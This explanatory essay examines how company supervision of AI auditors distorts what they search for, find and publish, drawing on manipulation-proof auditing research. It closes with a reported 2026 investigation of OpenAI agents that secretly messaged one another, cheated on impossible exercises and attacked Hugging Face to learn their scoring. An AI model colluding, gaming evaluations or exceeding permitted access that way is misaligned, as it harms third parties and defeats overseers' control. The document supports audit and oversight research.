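# Auditing an AI company while it watches: how supervised access affects what auditors ask, what they find and what they can publish

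## What supervised access is and how it can distort an audit

An outside researcher who audits an AI company may work in the company's offices, on a laptop the company has lent her. She might search a store of test records for every run from June in which a model tried to get around a restriction. An engineer who helped build the store sits nearby. He can tell her that the June records are missing a week when the logging software was down, which she might never have found out alone, but he can also see what she is searching for.

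The researcher is the auditor and the company is the auditee, a word that also fits a state under weapons inspection. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, a system or a process. They distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not. Usage varies, though, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people would call a hired consultant a third party. The label makes little difference here, because a company can watch a paid firm, an unpaid research group or a court's expert while they work.

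A query is anything the auditor asks for or runs, such as a prompt to a model, a data search, a request for a document or an interview question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has listed what investigators need after an AI system misbehaves, according to the trade news site The Decoder. They should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use an AI classifier to check how often similar incidents occurred in the training data. All of these are queries, and the company can learn more about the auditor's suspicions from some than from others. It learns little beyond the month from a request for all of June's transcripts, but the written instructions for a classifier come close to stating the suspicion.

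Access is supervised when the auditee can see, record or carry out the auditor's queries. A log of queries counts even if nobody has opened it. Remote access can be supervised too. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model through an API, the channel that customers' software uses. Those prompts still arrive on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs and outputs without consent, which implies that companies are able to view them.

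### How being seen changes an audit

An observer effect is a change in what the auditor asks, what the company supplies or what the report contains, caused by the company's ability to watch the audit.

Supervised access can distort an audit by changing what the auditor searches for. Suppose she wants to know whether managers overruled a safety team before a launch. The obvious search is the launch manager's name together with the word "override". But the manager's own department keeps the search log, so she searches for "launch checklist" instead, reads forty harmless documents and writes a clean report, one that finds no serious problem within its scope. Everything in the report is true. Nobody asked her to change her search, and perhaps nobody ever opened the log, but she changed it because someone might. This distortion is very hard to detect afterwards because no record shows the questions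 an auditor didn't ask.

For the company to adapt to an audit, someone has to read the auditor's queries and act on them in time. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 200 prompts asking for help to forge a prescription, and 40 of them succeed. The company's engineers see the prompts on Monday and add a filter for those phrasings by Wednesday. When the auditor repeats the test on Thursday, none of the prompts succeed, but a reworded request still does. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer with information about the tests can change the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Employees can adapt too. After an auditor asks one engineer about a meeting in March, a manager may gather the other four to get the dates straight, and the auditor then hears the same account from each of them.

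All of this can happen even when the company acts in good faith. Most people would want an engineer to fix a fault that an auditor had just exposed, but the report may then describe a different system from the one users had the week before.

The company's last chance to change the outcome is the report, where it can demand redaction, the removal of text. Suppose the auditor counts 31 cases in which an AI agent deleted a customer's files. This is an adverse finding, a problem the company would rather not see in print. The company objects that the figure reveals how many customers use the agent, so the published report says "a number of cases" instead. Redaction becomes an observer effect when seeing the auditor's queries gives the company extra time to prepare its objection. Its lawyers may have known for two weeks, for example, that the auditor was counting deletions. Without that extra time,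 redaction is not an observer effect, because a company with a right to redact would see the figure in the draft anyway.

A company's control over publication is a worry with or without the head start. Raji and colleagues argue that a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work when it manages the publication, and they point to the conflicting reports about an audit of the hiring-software firm HireVue by the consultancy ORCAA. Cuts to a report also limit what readers can check. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for basing a report's conclusion on facts that the report leaves out. This lets outsiders learn something from material that a company would never publish, but they cannot tell whether the missing facts are a detail or the main support for the conclusion.

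### Payment, future access, scope and the computers

Companies have other ways to influence an auditor, and these usually accompany observation. One way to distinguish them from observation is to ask which would remain if the engineer were gone and the log were switched off.

An auditor who depends on one client for her income has reason to please it even if the client never sees her queries. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier companies to work for. They want research into ways to pay auditors that don't go through the company being audited. This would be useful, but the company could still see the auditor's queries in the search log.

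Fear of losing future access can constrain even an auditor who takes no money. A reply from Redwood's side under Buck's post says that the group is mostly free of this constraint, because it depends little on official relationships with AI developers and could survive losing access. An organisation that did all its work inside AI companies could hardly claim this. Supervision adds to the pressure, because a company that sees the auditor's queries can take offence at the questions as well as the findings. The direct remedy for the fear of losing access is a right of access that the company cannot withdraw, but an auditor with that right may still work under supervision.

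An audit's scope is the set of models, dates and questions it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets an organisation technically meet a commitment while the serious risk goes unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry when they find something. A narrow scope is at least easy to disclose, because the report can list the dates and questions covered and readers can see what is missing. That list would not show a search that the auditor considered but decided not to run.

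Control of the computers is the hardest to separate from observation, because whoever runs a machine can usually read what people type into it. Still, a company can control what an auditor examines without watching her. If it copies its records onto a disk and she searches them in her own office, nobody at the company sees her searches, but the company has still decided what went on the disk. Software might also hide every query from the staff while the company's server returned answers from a safer model than the one customers use. More privacy would not help the auditor detect this. She would need to check that the model she tested is the one the company deploys, and Brundage and colleagues expect that check from the second of their four grades of audit upwards.

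Raji and colleagues, who surveyed audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, list five parts of an audit's design: scope, independence, the auditor's privileges, professional standards, and required follow-up after the report. Observation would fall under privileges, alongside access, rather than being listed separately. A law could grant an auditor generous access without specifying who may watch the audit.

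### Why companies watch, and why auditors may want them there

Companies mostly have good reasons to supervise auditors. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are valuable, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Privacy law protects some of the data auditors might want to read, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several AI companies could also carry knowledge from one to another, perhaps unintentionally. Cen and Alur therefore weigh access against trade secrets, security and privacy, and also consider the auditor's limited money and expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine sensitive information on monitored company devices or on the company's premises. They cite the practice in mergers, where advisers study a firm's confidential records in an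 isolated "clean room".

But most of these reasons concern information leaving the company. A company can stop an auditor from taking model weights or customers' names without knowing why she opened a particular transcript. Some monitoring of queries does improve security, since a sudden search across every customer's records could be the start of a theft. That risk justifies an alarm on bulk copying, but it does not obviously justify giving the people she is investigating a readable list of her questions. In practice, though, a single log may serve both purposes.

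Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, and in the same passage they ask for test environments that stop the auditee from observing or influencing the tests, so that nobody can "teach to the test". These two proposals are reasonably compatible when auditors are prompting a model, because designers can aim for mutual privacy, where neither side learns the other's secrets. They are harder to combine when auditors search internal documents, which sit on the company's systems and often make sense only to its staff.

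That last difficulty is why an auditor may want the engineer nearby. Company data can mislead an outsider when a label changes meaning mid-year, or when a dataset is a selection somebody made for another purpose. Casper and colleagues count technical assistance as a form of access in its own right. During the 2026 inquiry described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's staff answered questions about how they had built the datasets. An observer effect can also be welcome, as when an engineer who understands the question offers a better dataset than the one the auditor knew to ask for.

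Engineers also catch auditors' mistakes. A false accusation harms the company and can ruin the auditor's standing, so Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct facts and supply context at set points. They would keep its objections on record, and where appropriate in the final audit record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. An engineer who corrects a draft sees the questions after the auditor has asked most of them, whereas one at the next desk sees them while the remaining evidence can still change. An auditor who can call for help when she chooses probably gets most of the benefit while revealing less, although each call is itself a query and shows the engineer how far she has got.

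### Kinds of access

How much of an audit a company can see depends partly on the kind of access it gives the auditor. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and internal activity, and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers code, training data, internal test results and other records of how the company built and uses the model.

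Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the evidence clearly comes from the system under test and the company need not reveal its code. They acknowledge that such tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues think that black-box testing alone is too weak for a rigorous audit, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and several of the strongest methods for finding failures require access to the model's internals.

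An auditor who gets deeper access to a model may be supervised more closely than she was when she could only prompt it. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and run tests that the company never sees, but companies seldom hand over a copy of a closed model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any analysis she likes on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Someone else, probably the company, then has to control the system she uses. Requests for documents can be even more visible to the company, because an employee often has to read them in order to find the documents.

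### Four questions to ask of any audit

Reports seldom contain enough detail for a reader to judge these conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they described the setting of the evaluation, from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores don't measure how good the evaluations were. None of the six headings in the scoring template is devoted to what the company could see, so a report could score well on all of them without disclosing it.

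Four questions fill the gap, and they apply to a company or a state alike.

1. Who could see the queries? The answer should include logs that nobody is known to have read, and anyone who sat in on an interview. If no one at the auditee could see them, the auditor has no cause to soften a question on that account and the company has nothing to adapt to.

2. Who ran them? An auditor who types her own search can vary it on a hunch. If she passes the request to an employee, she gets the result of whatever the employee took her to mean.

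3. Who chose the material? A perfectly private search through a hand-picked folder is still a search through a hand-picked folder. The auditor can test the choice with a completeness check, which uses a second source to estimate how much of the relevant material she received. Failing that, she may have to rely on an attestation, the auditee's formal statement that the set is complete.

4. Who could cut the report? The grounds for cutting matter as much as the power to do it, and so does whether a reader can see where the cuts fell.

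## What a report is worth when the company can see the questions

People tend to look up different things when they think someone may be watching. Much of the evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The agency's surveillance of the internet wasn't new, but millions of people learned of it within a few days, so researchers could compare what they read and searched for before and after.

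In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After the disclosures of June 2013, visits fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) used Google's published data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble. After June 2013, searches fell for the terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the US government.

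Both studies depend on a single date, and other events around that time may have affected the results. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 drew readers to articles about terrorism, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. Google's data also show a term's relative popularity, not the number of searches, and neither study's data show why people stopped looking.

Neither study observed auditors, and the effect could be smaller or larger for them than for ordinary readers. It could be smaller because an auditor's job is to look, and her colleagues may notice if she doesn't, whereas a Wikipedia reader loses little by skipping an article on dirty bombs. But the auditor may have met the person who keeps the log, while the reader faced only a remote chance that an agency would pick her out of millions, so the effect could also be larger. The two studies make it plausible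 that supervised auditors avoid some searches, but they don't show how many problems the auditors miss as a result.

### Clean reports and adverse findings

An invented example shows why the number of missed problems matters so much. Suppose 30 per cent of AI models have a serious problem. An auditor working in private finds the problem in 80 per cent of those models and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of the rest.

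In 1,000 such audits, 300 models have the problem, and the auditor finds 240 of them and misses 60. Of the 700 sound models, she wrongly flags 35 and clears 665. She therefore writes 725 clean reports, of which 60 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a serious problem from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Now suppose that supervision cuts her detection rate to 30 per cent, because she avoids the revealing searches or because the company adapts to them. She finds 90 of the 300 problems and misses 210. She now writes 875 clean reports, and 210 of them are wrong, so a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 30 per cent to 24 per cent.

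Adverse findings lose less of their value under supervision. In a private audit, 240 of the 275 problems the auditor reports are real, or about 87 per cent. Under supervision, 90 of 125 are real, or 72 per cent. But a company that sees a false accusation coming will probably try to refute it. If its review cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, she makes only 7 false accusations and about 93 per cent of her adverse findings are real, a higher share than in the private audit, although she still misses 210 problems.

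The same results follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If p is the initial chance of a problem, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the chance of a problem after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. After an adverse finding, it is pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

| Audit (all figures invented) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a problem after a clean report | Chance of a problem after an adverse finding |
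|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 80% | 5% | 8% | 87% |
| Supervised | 30% | 5% | 24% | 72% |
| Supervised, and company review removes most false alarms | 30% | 1% | 23% | 93% |
| As above, but review also removes half of the true findings | 15% | 1% | 27% | 87% |

A clean report reassures readers only if the audit would probably have found a problem, and supervision makes that less likely. An adverse finding, by contrast, was made despite whatever the company did to prevent it. Its value depends on the ratio of d to f, and supervision can lower both. Even in the last row, where the company talks the auditor out of half of her true findings, an adverse finding is as convincing as one from a private audit, though a clean report is nearly worthless.

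The asymmetry rests on several assumptions, including that supervision lowers the detection rate. If an engineer's help raised it to 90 per cent instead, a clean report would bring the chance of a problem down to about 4 per cent, half the figure for the private audit. Whether supervision raises or lowers the rate probably depends on the question. An engineer's help with a confusing database is very useful for counting incidents, but less so for finding out whether the company hid them.

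The example also assumes the same detection rate for every problem, but a company has most reason to hide the worst ones. If it succeeds, the adverse findings that reach the public will be true but minor, and a reader who sees them may wrongly conclude that the audit would have caught more serious problems.

Readers also need to know whether an audit was private or supervised. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should use the average detection rate of 55 per cent, which gives a 17 per cent chance of a problem after a clean report. A company that allowed a private audit therefore gains by proving it. An auditor can recover some of the report's lost value with evidence about her own detection rate, such as a completeness check like the one outside investigators made at OpenAI in 2026.

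### Auditees that knew the test

At the extreme, an auditee knows the test so well that a clean result is worth almost nothing. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the official emissions test. The laboratory test followed a fixed schedule of speeds, and the software detected it from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The car ran its pollution controls properly during the test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions from cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen didn't need to watch any particular inspection because the test was always the same, and repeating it in the laboratory would only have produced more clean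 results.

When Meta wanted to make scam advertisements in Japan harder to find, it had to guess the questions regulators would ask. Its public Ad Library lets anyone search Facebook and Instagram advertisements by keyword. Meta knew that Japanese regulators were using the library as a "simple test" of its work against scams, according to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. A memo written afterwards recorded fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators,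 investigators, and journalists".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this wasn't misleading because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair answer about the advertisements it deleted. But a regulator also wants to use a few searches to judge all the other advertisements, and couldn't do so once Meta had removed the ones that the same searches would find. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as Meta monitoring the regulators' own keywords. The Reuters account doesn't go that far, since the keywords came from Japanese users of the library in general. Apparently those were enough for Meta to guess what regulators would search for.

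### Manipulation-proof auditing

Computer scientists have studied how much an auditor can still guarantee when the company knows her questions. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced the idea of a manipulation-proof audit. In the paper's set-up, a regulator sends loan applicants' details to a lender's model and receives a yes or no for each. She wants to estimate the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, known as demographic parity.

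The regulator audits a model, h, by asking about a set of applicants, S, called the audit set. The lender answers truthfully during the audit. Afterwards it may replace h with a different model, h', perhaps a more profitable one, as long as h' gives the same answer as h for every applicant in S. The regulator could catch a changed answer in S by repeating her questions, but she has no earlier answers to compare for applicants outside S. Her estimate of the gap between the groups is manipulation-proof to within some margin if the gap under every permitted h' stays within that margin of her estimate.

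A random sample can accurately estimate the gap in h and still fail this test. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the regulator queries half of one group and the lender can choose a model that produces any set of answers for that group. The lender can then move the gap by up to 0.5 by changing its answers for the half she didn't query.

The regulator can do better if she knows what family of models the lender uses. Suppose the lender accepts everyone above some income. If the model refuses an applicant with $30,000 and accepts one with $31,000, she can work out the answer for nearly everybody else, and the lender can't change those answers without changing one of the two she has on record. Yan and Zhang's best algorithm picks each question to minimise the number of further questions she would need in the worst case. It stops when all the models still consistent with the answers have nearly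 the same gap. No deterministic algorithm needs fewer questions in the worst case, but computing the right questions is intractable, so they also offer a randomised approximation.

This advantage disappears when the lender's family of models is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a finite set of possible applicants, two groups, yes-or-no decisions, and a family containing every possible way of assigning those decisions. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor queries. They prove that, for any audit set S and any audited model h, the distance between the lowest and the highest gap that the lender can produce while obeying the rule is exactly

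2 − (s₁ + s₀).

The gap here is signed, so it runs from −1, where the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to +1, where it does the reverse. The formula doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor chose or what the model answered, so an auditor who picks each question carefully gets the same guarantee as one who draws the same number from each group at random. This also applies to an auditor who doesn't know the lender's family of models, because she can't rule anything out.

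No real lender's models can produce every possible pattern of decisions, so the paper also covers a weaker condition, based on large models that memorise their training data and still predict well on new data. The family of models must be able to match any answers on any audit set up to a certain size, and to track group membership, or its opposite, among everyone else with a limited error rate. Under this condition, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance, which again depends only on the proportions queried and the error rate, and they conclude that no method can beat random sampling here either. This conclusion is less secure than in the first case, because a lower bound does not rule out that a clever choice of applicants would sometimes narrow the true range.

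### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose each group has 500 applicants. The auditor queries the lender's model about 50 from each group, and the model accepts 25 of each 50, so the measured gap is zero.

If she drew the names at random and the lender didn't know which applicants belonged to the audit, sampling error is the main uncertainty. The standard error of the gap is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50), which is 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap therefore runs from about −0.20 to 0.20.

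Now suppose the lender knows S and can change every other answer. It keeps its answers for the 100 queried applicants, accepts the other 450 in the first group and rejects the other 450 in the second. The first group's acceptance rate is then 475 out of 500, or 0.95, and the second's is 25 out of 500, or 0.05. The gap is 0.90, yet every answer in the auditor's file is still correct. The lender could equally favour the second group, so the gap can range from −0.90 to +0.90. That range is 1.80 wide, which matches the formula for shares of one tenth.

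Asking more questions would help, but the auditor would have to query 450 of the 500 applicants in each group to be sure that the gap couldn't exceed 0.10 in either direction. This again assumes that the model accepts half of them.

Keeping S secret takes much less effort, and it continues to help after the audit. A lender that doesn't know S can't tell which answers it has to preserve. If it later changes its decisions on 50 of the 1,000 applicants, chosen without knowledge of S, and the auditor repeats her 100 queries, she has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing every change. The theorem allows a random audit set but assumes that the lender sees it before choosing its new model, as a lender that can read the query log would.

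Random questions would also help the auditor who avoided the word "override". A random draw doesn't reveal her suspicions, so she has no reason to soften it. But random draws often miss rare events. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a model deceiving its user, 300 random transcripts have only a 26 per cent chance of including one. She would be more likely to find the deception by searching for it directly, but that search would reveal her suspicions to the company.

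### How likely the worst case is

The 0.90 gap is a limit that a real lender would be unlikely to reach, because accepting or rejecting people purely by group would mean lending a lot of money to the wrong ones. To see how much manipulation ordinary models allow, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues trained four kinds of model on three datasets, which covered 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and the incomes of 22,268 people. The simplest were linear models and the most flexible were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. They used 500 combinations of settings in all and assumed that the auditor would check 10 per cent of each dataset.

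More flexible models left more room for manipulation. On the student and income data, the most flexible ones could move the gap across almost its whole range. The models that predicted best on new data were mostly much less flexible, and an auditor could check them easily, so a lender that wanted only good predictions would tend to choose one of these.

A lender that wanted to evade the audit could choose a more flexible kind of model, which in the paper's experiments usually lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the small student dataset. But this figure compares the best model of each kind. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the unfair model that the lender would swap in later, which could be much lower.

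All of these experiments use yes-or-no models that work on tables of data, and none tests a chatbot. A chatbot can receive so many different prompts that any audit covers almost none of them, which suggests that the problem is at least as hard for chatbots.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how an auditor can get more out of each question when the model's owner returns an explanation with each answer. The auditor wants to know whether the model uses a particular feature, such as a home postcode that might stand in for race. One kind of explanation, a counterfactual, shows her the most similar applicant who would have received the opposite answer. For a linear model, one query with a counterfactual is enough, because the model uses postcode if the two applicants differ in it. For a decision tree, the number of queries can grow with the size of the tree. These results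 assume that the owner's answers and explanations are truthful, so they save an auditor time but don't protect her from a company that lies.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that each contain one person from every protected group, and the auditor never sees the model's decision on any individual. She learns little beyond how fair the model is, which reduces the risk that she could reconstruct the model from her queries. This could weaken one of the company's reasons for supervising her.

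### False answers during the audit

Yan and Zhang's lender answers truthfully during the audit. A company that sees the questions as they arrive could also answer falsely, giving the auditor decisions that its real customers would not get. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate the minimum number of false answers it would need by taking the part of the unfairness gap that exceeds what the auditor tolerates and multiplying it by the number of people queried in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, the company can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers.

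An excess of 0.01 over the limit is well below the sampling error of an audit this size. A gap that exceeds the limit by 0.10 matters more, and hiding it takes 20 false answers out of 400, or one in 20. Fewer are needed when one group is small, so if only 40 of the 400 people belong to a minority, four false answers are enough.

An auditor can set traps by including people for whom she already knows the true answers, perhaps because she obtained them earlier through the company's public service. Suppose she plants five traps among the 400 people, and the company has an 80 per cent chance of missing each one. By the paper's formula, she has about an 18 per cent chance of catching a company that falsifies 20 answers, and a 2 per cent chance if it falsifies two. More traps would help, but each needs an independent source for the true answer, which is hard to find for a model that the company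 hasn't released. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit set cryptographically inside a much larger one, so that the company has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

They also describe work by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025), in which the auditor detects manipulation by comparing the answers with what she already knows about the right ones. Like the traps, this depends on secrecy, because it works only if the company doesn't know exactly what she knows. An auditor who prepares her comparison on the company's laptop may reveal that knowledge.

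Access to the inside of the model gives auditors a different kind of check. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. To make the false response plausible, they always substituted a similar input that the model placed in the opposite class with about the same confidence. They then trained detectors to tell honest responses from false ones, and tested them on models not used in training.

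They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the detector was also given the model's raw numerical output, by another 0.06 with the last layer of internal activity, and by 0.05 with the first layer. The middle layer added almost nothing. A developer can easily change a yes to a no, but inventing internal activity that fits both the question and the answer is harder.

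When the answers were honest, more queries improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than deeper access did. An auditor who trusts the answers may therefore be right to ask for a larger sample, but one who suspects the company of falsifying them needs to see inside the model.

An average score of about 0.7 would be too low to justify accusing anyone over a single answer, and the simulated models had only five input features each. The detectors also learned from labelled examples of the same trick they were later tested on. Goyal and colleagues didn't test them on a different trick, but in a separate experiment they trained detectors to recognise lies told by large language models. With full access and the most data, those detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

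## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an AI agent must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they used the messages to work out how to cheat. According to METR, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how their work would be scored. Hugging Face shut the last of them out on 13 July.

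On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR published the results on 26 August, with a dated log of what the investigators asked for, what they received and when OpenAI saw each draft. Readers can use the log to trace how the company's choices affected the findings.

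### The questions, the dates and the access

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. A company might welcome it because it could shift some of the blame to a flawed test, but the answer was useful. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR found that this drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

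Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

METR had wanted more than this. Shortly before the agreement, it had proposed a general procedure for such incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it.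 For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see what difference it makes.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely matched questions in METR's proposal, but the inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful, or how training had produced the behaviour.

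The access also fell short of what METR had proposed. The investigators received transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, an unreleased research model that OpenAI called the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun an exercise with different instructions to see whether the model behaved differently.

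OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the second date, but checking the first was out of scope. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had used a secret message board throughout May and June and that staff didn't notice for weeks. Most of that activity fell outside the chosen period, as did the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Critics objected particularly to the exclusion of the later compromises, because an AI company that loses control of its own systems may be in more danger than one whose models attack somebody else's. The dates suit an inquiry into the attack on Hugging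 Face, but OpenAI also had the most to lose from a broader inquiry.

Even within those dates, nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the server with a fresh copy on 6 July and attested that this had erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that day, and they relied on another attestation from OpenAI that they were missing no critical steps from the period.

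METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. This probably created less financial dependence than a fee would have, because the credits went towards the investigation itself. More practically, the arrangement let OpenAI decide how quickly the investigators could work. At first they could process 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At the investigators' request, OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

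The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They asked for data and OpenAI supplied it, so the company could see from each request what they wanted to examine next.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators worked mainly from transcripts of the agents and a copy of the message board. The transcripts showed what each agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board with about 150,000 entries. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and the investigators reduced them to just over 70,000 separate messages and files.

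The full board arrived late on the last day of the visit. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they had had little time with the broader data and didn't know how complete it was.

OpenAI had selected the 285 or so transcripts itself. During the second visit it explained that it had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the flaws that the agents exploited. An engineer might search this way to reconstruct a break-in, but the method favours agents that were hacking and could miss one that had spent three days organising the others. The investigators had also been asked about the agents' collaboration, so they needed the organisers' transcripts as much as the hackers'.

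On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They described it as optional and said they were happy to go ahead with the data they had, as long as the report made its limits clear. OpenAI chose to use the existing data because assembling the full set would take substantially longer. If the plan had stayed the same, the public would have received a report based on these 285 transcripts, with a warning about its limits.

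But the investigators measured how much was missing, and after seeing the result, OpenAI collected a larger set. This time it used a simple selection rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from its two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the message board's location on the server followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

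| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Tokens a minute | How complete the transcripts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | Contained the authors of roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Contained the authors of well over 95% of messages on the board |

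A transparent rule is easier to audit than a list of incriminating keywords. The investigators could work out that the rule would leave out any agent whose record never mentioned the board. But they could not run the search themselves, so they still needed evidence that OpenAI had applied the rule properly.

### The completeness check

The investigators had two records of the same events: the message board and the agents' transcripts. When an agent posted a message, the message should have appeared on the board and the command that posted it should have appeared in the agent's transcript. If a message was on the board but no transcript contained the command, a transcript was probably missing or incomplete.

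On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments. An AI model searched the 285 transcripts for the agent that had written each message. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the model could match only three of them to an agent. In their next draft, the investigators told OpenAI that their transcripts probably covered a minority of the relevant activity.

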